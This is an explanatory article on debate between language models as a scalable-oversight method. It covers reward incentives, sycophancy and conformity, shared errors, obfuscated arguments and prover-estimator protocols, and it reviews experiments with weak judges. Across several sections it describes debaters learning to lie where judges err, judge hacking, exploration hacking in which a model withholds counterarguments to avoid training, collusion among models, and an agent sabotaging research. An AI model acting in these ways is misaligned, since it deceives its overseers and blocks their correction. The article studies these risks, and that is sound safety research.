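# Persuasion and correction incentives in debates between language models: truthfulness, shared errors and sycophancy

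## What is rewarded when language models debate?

In a debate between language models, two or more models, or several copies of one model, answer a question and respond to one another's arguments before a final answer is reached. A language model can generate a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and debate is intended to expose the wrong answers. Whether it does depends heavily on what the models are rewarded for. Some designs reward a model for persuading a judge. Others reward it for giving a correct answer, for changing another model's answer, or for ending in agreement with the rest. Many give no reward because they involve no training.

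### Two setups under one name

The older setup is judged debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. Developers often train a model by having people judge its outputs, but this stops working once the outputs are too difficult for those people to judge. The search for solutions is called scalable oversight. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving describes debate as a variant of Christiano's earlier work on splitting a complex question into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. He also compares it to self-play, in which a program improves at chess or Go by playing against itself.

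In a debate, two models see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who is a person in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever model said the most useful true thing. Each model is trained to maximize its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, because nobody assigns the sides. The debate is needed only during training; afterwards, a user can take a model's opening answer and skip the debate.

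In a common variant, a proposer offers a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both roles, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model rather than a person supplies the score.) The natural comparison is consultancy, where a single model argues for its answer to the judge without an opponent.

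Peer discussion came later and had a different purpose. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to get better answers from existing models. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to use them as additional advice and update its answer. This can repeat for several rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formally describe a version in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Each model's new response depends on the question, its own previous response and the other models' previous responses, and a majority vote after the last round determines the final answer. The process involves no judge and no training. Du and colleagues compare it to a person solving an exam problem in two ways and growing more confident when the results match.

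Much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for two different setups. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, which helps a judge assess answers that the judge could not produce or verify alone, from debate for answer generation, which is meant to improve the models' joint output. The difference also matters when interpreting evidence, because the two setups fail in different ways. A judged debate can reach the wrong result even if one debater is right throughout, because the judge decides the outcome. In peer discussion, the participants decide the outcome themselves, so a model that gives up a correct answer also removes a correct vote.

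### What a reward does

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response is given a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The weights are the many internal numbers that determine how likely each possible response is. One common procedure draws several responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The model doesn't need to want the reward or know that it exists. Saying that a design "rewards" a model for something is shorthand for this adjustment.

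Prompting a model to win an argument differs from training it to win. A prompt changes the model's input in one conversation but not its weights, so the model can only use ways of arguing that it already has. Training runs the debate many times and reinforces whatever raises the score, which may include tactics that no designer would have thought to request. Cooperation shows the same difference. Park, Han and colleagues observe in *MAPoRL* (2025) that models can simulate collaboration when prompted, although they have not been trained to collaborate effectively.

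A debater's prompt can conflict with its reward. Kenton and colleagues try two prompts for their critic. One instructs it to present the strongest evidence against the proposer's solution. The other, the "Honest Broker" prompt, instructs it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. Both prompts are paired with the same reward, which rises when the judge rejects the solution. An honest broker that confirms a correct solution therefore follows its prompt but lowers its reward. With enough training, the reward would probably influence the critic more than the prompt does, though the extent is an empirical question.

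### Four things to pay for

Suppose the right answer to a question is A. Model 1 answers A, and Models 2 and 3 answer B. After reading one another's reasoning, all three answer B. Which models have earned a reward?

When rewards are based on a judge's verdict, the judge determines what is rewarded. Suppose a judge reads the debate and picks an answer, and each model is rewarded if that was the answer it opened with. If the judge picks B, Models 2 and 3 are rewarded and Model 1 is not. If the judge picks A, Model 1 is rewarded even though it has since abandoned A. In the two-player scheme that Kenton and colleagues use, the judge votes eight times, the proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Whether an answer is true affects the reward only through the judge's decision. If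 the judge makes systematic errors, training can strengthen the arguments that exploit them, which is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues therefore train on the reward but record accuracy separately, to check whether the reward still tracks anything of value.

A verifiable reward replaces the judge's opinion with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. All three models end on the wrong answer, B, so each receives 0. If the designer also scores the opening answers, Model 1 receives 1 for its A and then 0 for its B, so training discourages switching from A to B. The drawback is that someone must already have the solution or a reliable test for it. Often nobody does, which is why scalable oversight is a problem.

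A model can also be rewarded for changing another model's answer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a "sender" model's reward can depend solely on how much a "receiver" model's belief shifts. Under that rule, Models 2 and 3 would be rewarded because Model 1 switched to their answer, B, and they would earn the same reward if B were correct. A correction incentive rewards only changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so no model would earn it here. Some designs would also penalize Models 2 and 3 for the change. Park and colleagues, for example, combine a score for correctness with bonuses and penalties of this sort.

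Lastly, a design can reward agreement. One reward in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to any answer that matches the majority at the end of a discussion and 0 to any other, without checking it against a known solution. Under this reward, all three models receive 1, but Model 1 would have received 0 if it had kept answer A.

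| What earns the reward | Model 1 (A, then B) | Models 2 and 3 (B throughout) | Behaviour that training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, if the judge picks B | 0 | 1 each | Whatever arguments won over this judge |
| A verified correct final answer | 0 | 0 | None in this case; on other questions, ending on the right answer |
| A change in another model's answer | 0 | 1 each | Moving others, in either direction |
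| Agreement with the final majority | 1 | 1 each | Giving the answer the group is likely to settle on |

Rewarding agreement and rewarding verified answers can push training in opposite directions, a sharper contrast than the table shows. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, the recorded majority answer is B, and training samples four new answers, three B and one A. An agreement reward gives each B 1 and the A 0, for an average of 0.75. Each B is 0.25 above the average and the A is 0.75 below it, so training makes the correct answer rarer. A verifiable reward gives the A 1 and each B 0, for an average of 0.25. The A is then 0.75 above the average and each B is 0.25 below it, so training makes the correct answer more common.

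Rewarding agreement can still be reasonable. When most models are right, the majority answer can stand in for a solution key, so rewarding agreement and rewarding correctness favor the same answer. The problem arises only on questions where the majority is wrong, and the reward can't be used to identify those questions.

### Why three models might agree on a wrong answer

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* that agreement among three models may be three pieces of evidence or one decision that the other two copied. The models in the example could have come to agree on B in several ways, and papers do not always use different names for them.

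Sycophancy originally described how models respond to users. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a model is sycophantic when it goes along with something a user believes, or seems to believe, even though it is illogical or false. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the term to excessive agreement between models, where harmony takes priority over each model's role in the debate. In both uses, the model gives in despite the evidence or its own better answer.

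A model that yields in a debate is not always being sycophantic. Guo and colleagues ask a model the same question many times before anyone objects, and compute the entropy of its answers, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of samples that gave each option. Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer. If Model 1 answers A a hundred times out of a hundred and then yields to B, they would count that as pure sycophancy. If it answers A 55 times and B 45 times, the entropy is close to one bit, the maximum for two options, and yielding looks more like an unsure party responding to new information. Entropy measures consistency but not accuracy, so a model that gives up a consistent mistake after a good objection would also count as sycophantic.

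*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) defines conformity as a model revising its answer simply because most of its peers agree on a different one. If Model 1 switched because it was outnumbered two to one, it conformed, however good the other models' reasoning was. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also distinguishes conformity to a group from sycophancy towards a user. Guo and colleagues use "conformity" for any yielding to a user's pushback, but here it means adopting a group's answer because the group holds it.

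Shared error needs no influence at all. Models 2 and 3 both answered B before they had read anything, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from similar text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the event that two models both accept the same false claim, and write its rate as

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

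where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the more accurate model errs only where the other one does, the rate is 5%, ten times as high, with no change in either model's accuracy. In that case a comparison of the two models exposes none of the better one's mistakes. The exam-taker who solves a problem by two routes gains confidence only because the routes could have failed separately.

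Models that collude coordinate for gain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and notes that many safety methods, including scalable oversight, depend on models not cooperating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a formal definition under which models collude if switching from one set of strategies to another leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off. The paper amends this definition to also require that the models communicate, openly or implicitly. Two models that happen to share a misconception do not meet the amended definition. It plausibly covers three models that have learned, under a reward for agreement, to repeat whatever the first speaker answers, because each gets its full reward while the designer, who wanted correct answers, is worse off.

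### What final accuracy hides

A model's answer can move in four ways over a discussion.

| Before | After | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct answer kept | None |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | Model 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Helpful flip | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Error kept, or one error exchanged for another | Models 2 and 3 |

In the example, the majority vote was B both before and after the discussion. A researcher who scores only the vote would record no change, even though the group's only correct answer has disappeared. Such losses matter because a dissenting answer is often the only sign to an outside reader that something needs checking.

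The same thing happens in aggregate. Accuracy after a discussion equals accuracy before it, plus the share of answers that flip from wrong to right, minus the share that flip from right to wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at the start. Accuracy stays at 60% if the discussion changes no answers, but also if it corrects half of the 40 wrong answers and spoils a third of the 60 right ones, since each of those is 20 answers. A designer would want to treat these two groups of models quite differently, because the first is inert and the second is highly persuadable.

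Suppressing harmful flips is also not enough, because a model that never changes its answer makes no helpful flips either. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) makes this point by distinguishing negative persuasion, from right to wrong, from positive persuasion, from wrong to right, and argues that models should resist the first and be open to the second.

Even a full count of flips doesn't show why the models flipped. Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again, so Batra and colleagues run a control in which the same models reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing any peer's response. Only the difference between the two conditions counts as the effect of discussion. A helpful flip may still be deference, because a model that follows a confident peer that happens to be right gets the same score as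 one that follows the argument.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that argument favours the truth. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds for the judges and models in use, a persuasion incentive has the same effect as a correction incentive and doesn't require a solution key. Reward and accuracy should then rise together during training, and among peers a correct minority should persuade a mistaken majority more often than a mistaken minority persuades a correct majority.

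The rival hypothesis is that rewarding debaters for persuasion can make them more persuasive without making them more truthful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised this possibility early by questioning whether people can accurately judge a debate when the debaters are better than they are at persuading and deceiving. On this view, a reward for winning, changing others' minds or agreeing reinforces whatever behaviour earns it. Answers improve only to the extent that something outside the conversation ties the reward to being right. Reward should then keep rising after accuracy has levelled off or begun to fall, and discussion should produce more unanimity without a matching gain in correct answers.

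## Why should paying a debater to persuade favour the truth?

Rewarding persuasion may favour the truth because each debater has an opponent who is rewarded for exposing false claims. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. If one debater, Alice, opens with a false answer, her opponent, Bob, can improve his chance by showing the judge what is wrong with it. If exposing the flaw is easier than hiding it, Alice loses and would have done better with a true answer. The same reasoning applies to Bob. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both should therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

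The argument depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything that matters about the two places, because each reply deals only with the objection before it. If both debaters pick their strongest replies, this single line of argument is evidence of which answer the full set of arguments would support.

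Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They objected that a designer has no independent definition of honesty to reward, and that two debaters with a common interest could tell consistent lies.

### How far a limited judge can reach

Irving and colleagues study what a weak judge could decide in principle by replacing the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one model gives it a solution to check, it can also answer questions in NP, the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proof of "yes". If a second model can respond, the first model's claim stands only if that model has a move that the judge accepts after every possible reply. With polynomially many turns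 and optimal play, debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and claims 15 from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The 15 is right, so Bob disputes the 11. She splits that into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the 5. After about seven halvings, Alice is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has done only a few additions and one primality test. For numbers of up to *n* binary digits, the debate takes about *n* rounds, while counting the primes directly would mean going through 2ⁿ numbers.

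The theorem guarantees that, for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will pick the correct answer if both debaters play optimally. It assumes that the debaters find the best move, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies the checking rule without error. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates judged by people.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by the number of bits of a debate the judge must read. In its protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or gives the location of one faulty step. The judge reads that location, Alice's entry for the step and the two entries that feed into it. For a circuit of *s* logic gates, this comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The paper also proves that,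 for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge can reach a verdict by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The judge reads very little, but the whole verdict depends on it, because nothing else in the debate corrects a mistake about the disputed step. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who checks that step correctly.

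### When does the truth win?

Real judges make mistakes, so it helps to work out how good a judge has to be. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the true side of a question when one debater defends the truth, the other defends the most convincing falsehood, and both argue as well as they can. Assume that the debaters are equally skilled and each win half the time when they open with the same answer. Alice's chances of winning are then:

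| Alice's opening answer | Bob opens with the truth | Bob opens with the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1/2 | *q* |
| False | 1 − *q* | 1/2 |

The true answer gives Alice better odds in both columns if *q* is above 1/2, and the false answer does if *q* is below 1/2. A debater free to choose its side therefore does best by arguing for the truth only when *q* exceeds 1/2 on that question. The judge doesn't need to be especially good, since even a *q* of 0.55 pushes training towards the truth, though the signal is weak.

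However, a judge with a good average *q* can still reward lying on some questions. Suppose *q* is 0.86 on 90% of questions and 0.30 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.80, but on the second group a lie beats the truth 70% of the time, so a well-trained debater learns to lie on those questions. Alice and Bob have the same incentives, so at equilibrium both open with the same false answer, and the judge sees no disagreement to investigate.

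A less capable debater might be more truthful here. If it knows the right answers but can't tell which questions the judge gets wrong, its best policy is to tell the truth on all of them, because 0.80 is more than 1/2. If more training teaches it to recognise those questions, it becomes a better debater, but its share of correct answers falls from 100% to 90%.

The one experiment in the 2018 proposal shows errors clustering in this way. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs took turns revealing six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. One program always argued for the right digit, and the other had to commit itself to a wrong one in advance. The judge sided with the honest program in 88.9% of games, although it could identify only 59.4% of images from six random pixels. Without the advance commitment, it sided with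 the honest program in 74.4% of games. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the programs could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest program could not disprove an 8 by revealing black where an 8 has a stroke.

Making both debaters more persuasive doesn't necessarily raise *q*. As a simple model, give the true side a persuasiveness score *t* and the false side a score *f*, and let

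*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*t* − *f*)).

With *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, *q* is about 0.73. Training that adds 1 to both scores does not change *q*. Training that adds 1 to *t* and 2.5 to *f* lowers *q* to about 0.38, and lying becomes the better strategy even though both sides argue better. Persuasion training helps only if the true side gains more from it. The true side seems likely to gain more from skills such as spotting contradictions, since a false case usually contains more of them, but this seems much less likely for skills such as sounding confident, which work equally well for any answer.

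In consultancy, the consultant is rewarded only for getting the judge to accept its answer. Arguing for the truth brings more reward only if the judge accepts well-defended true answers more often than well-defended false ones. The judge has to tell them apart without help, because no other model is rewarded for exposing a lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models they had not trained to debate on code and logic problems. Consultants made judges more likely to agree with their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Adding a critic reduced the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The other two pairings showed no benefit, and in those the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

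Rewarding wins can also go wrong when the judge is unbiased. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater states 98% and the dishonest one 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, the higher number looks better, so the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. They propose replacing the win with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to the debater whose stated probability is accurate. Under a logarithmic rule, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest debater comes out ahead by about 0.09 points on average.

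### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem in the same human debates. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a flaw neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The prime-counting example does not have this problem because Bob always knows which half of Alice's claim is false.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Dividing the claim further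 doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But in the physics questions they studied, obfuscated arguments looked just like honest ones.

They also describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, builds on it and repeats the process. After many repetitions, some of the subclaims are almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which. If one step in a thousand is false and the judge can check only one at random, the judge will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. A judge who distrusts every long argument will also reject sound ones, because honest arguments in these debates were long too. In two partial examples,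 less than half of the honest argument took around 30 steps.

On such questions the premise of the equilibrium argument is false, because refuting the lie is harder than telling it. The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out, since its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion would need many flaws.

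### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to limit how much work an honest debater must do to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires this work to be polynomial, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step that he believes is wrong, and the judge consults human judgement on that step alone. The honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

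People often disagree, so a further theorem treats each human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she leaves one out because she estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The true side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The result also depends on the conclusion not changing much when individual judgements shift slightly.

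Both theorems take human judgement as the standard of truth, either as a fixed answer or as an average over many answers. The paper explicitly leaves open what happens when that judgement is wrong on some subset of questions. The 10% of questions where *q* is 0.30 would be such a subset.

The protocol can also be impractical. Alice has to produce every step, which leaves no room for obfuscation, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-judgeable form of an argument can be far too long for a model to write, even when the model's own computation is short. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters focus on one disputed part, so they don't have to write out the whole argument.

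### Making ignorance costly for both sides

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the debate to one subclaim at a time, but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something that a person can judge directly. Alice's score rises by the size of Bob's error if she named the right direction and falls by the same amount if she named the wrong one. The protocol also compares Bob's estimates from one round to the next and penalises him if they are inconsistent.

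Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can also state that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent with rejecting her main claim. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In the older protocol, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Here Alice has to find an error in Bob's estimates, but the obfuscation hides the flaw from her too.

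An honest Alice is in a better position because, if her subclaims are true and Bob gives them low probabilities, she can pick the one he is most wrong about and earn a reward equal to his error. Bob's best defence is to spread small doubts over many subclaims, so the protocol works only for arguments whose conclusions remain likely despite such doubts. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has *ρ* = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has *ρ* = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the proof fails.

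The main theorem guarantees Alice a positive average reward for honesty, whatever Bob does, if a stable argument exists and she can answer every subclaim in it. If she is dishonest, some estimator with only moderately more computing power than hers can keep her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. This second result holds even without stability. Unstable arguments lose on average even when they are correct, so the protocol misses some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

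In a companion theorem about the outcome of training, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly at an equilibrium where Bob always gives his best response to her strategy. The conditions are demanding. To guarantee 95% correct answers with *ρ* = 4 and three levels of subclaims, stability can fail on only about 0.004% of questions, and the same limit applies to failures in Alice's ability to answer the subclaims.

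Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The guarantee is also about average rewards, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The result again assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. An earlier preprint contained an error in the theorem, which the July 2026 version fixes with a new definition of stability.

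### What would have to hold in practice

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by producing false results. It rests on four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means answering correctly in nearly all cases, the agent stays that accurate in use, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

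The claim about training is uncertain because an equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. Irving and colleagues had already described one such failure, in which two debaters both become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and lying becomes a winning strategy again for a while. Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

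To keep the agent accurate in use, they propose continuing the debates and the training throughout deployment. This is reasonable only where a few errors do little damage before the next update, so they imagine the agent in an offline data centre that is reset after each task. Every research paper would be debated repeatedly before anyone used it. They acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a handful of bad actions could be catastrophic.

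Whether good play means correct answers depends on the protocol and the judge. Prover-estimator debate would supply part of the proof, but a debater could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might not notice. Buhl and colleagues separate the judge's random errors from its systematic ones. Random errors pull *q* towards 1/2 but leave it above 1/2, and they should average out over training. Systematic errors can push *q* below 1/2, and further training then makes the debater lie more reliably.

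They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and describe the overall argument as "not strong with current techniques". Developers can test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, where debate is most needed. One suggestion is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Another, from the 2018 proposal, is to take a majority vote of several judges, which helps only if the judges don't share a bias.

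## Do weak judges decide better after a debate?

Debate can favour the truth only if judges side with it more often than not, even against the most convincing falsehood. The easiest way for researchers to test this is to prompt existing models, without further training, to argue about questions with known answers, show the transcript to a weaker model or a person, and count the correct verdicts. They can also select for persuasiveness by having a model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to win.

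The count means little without a baseline, and most studies use consultancy, which can badly mislead a judge. Debate might beat consultancy and still be no better than letting the judge answer alone or showing it a proposed answer without arguments.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The best-known early result comes from models that are now long out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model received a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy defended a different answer for three rounds. The judge saw the question and the arguments but not the story. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

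With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. A model that read the story scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, averaged over debates in which the two debaters swapped sides, so that neither benefited from having the easier answer. They converted win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Both measures can be calculated without knowing which answer is right. To raise a debater's rating, the researchers sampled up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the most convincing. In some runs, another model also criticised the drafts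 and the debater revised them.

Higher-rated debaters argued better for both answers, but they improved more when defending the right one, and judges became more accurate. Consultants selected for persuasiveness in the same way improved most when defending the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The most likely reason for the difference is that debaters face an opponent, who can quote the passage that contradicts them if they misrepresent the story.

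That explanation also shows how narrow the result is. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it. When they reviewed the human judges' mistakes, they found that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had quoted the wrong passages. Persuading the judge largely meant finding the right evidence. Some readers objected at the time that the paper's title presents a finding from one reading task as a general rule, and proposed changing "leads" to "led".

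### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, because the debaters know facts that the judge doesn't. Debate is also meant to help when the debaters are simply more capable than the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both cases on nine tasks. Three were reading tasks with an article hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

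Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. On the reading tasks, debate also beat letting the judge guess without the article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself.

When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. On these text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, probably because that model was too weak to follow the arguments. It also reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

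Kenton and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A judge who heard only this model tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. This is probably better for training, because a judge who approves whatever a model already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

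Newer debaters do not remove the difficulty if the judge is very weak. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate. Picking at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, so the judges learned which answers were in contention but apparently nothing about which was better. They averaged 57.0% after reading cases that the two models had written independently.

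Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the contest with a joint search for the point in dispute, during which either model may change its position. This raised accuracy to 62.1%. The judge contributed little, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. Always trusting the stronger model would have given 64.6% accuracy. With more capable judges, however, ordinary debate was about three points more accurate than the cooperative version. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which records judges' beliefs before and after a debate, also finds a divide between judges who can use the arguments and those who can't.

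### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden evidence and the assigned sides. Their proposer writes its own solution, and a critic from the same model reads it, decides whether to agree and explains why. Both then make further speeches before a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in the 2024 experiments because the consultant also defends its own solution.

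The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The judges solved far fewer of the puzzles than the debaters did. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5%. The gaps on code were smaller, at 9 to 13 percentage points.

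Because most of the proposed solutions are right, a judge can score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each of the two classes, right solutions and wrong ones, F1 is

2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the members of the class that the judge labels correctly, FP the solutions it wrongly puts in the class, and FN the members it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

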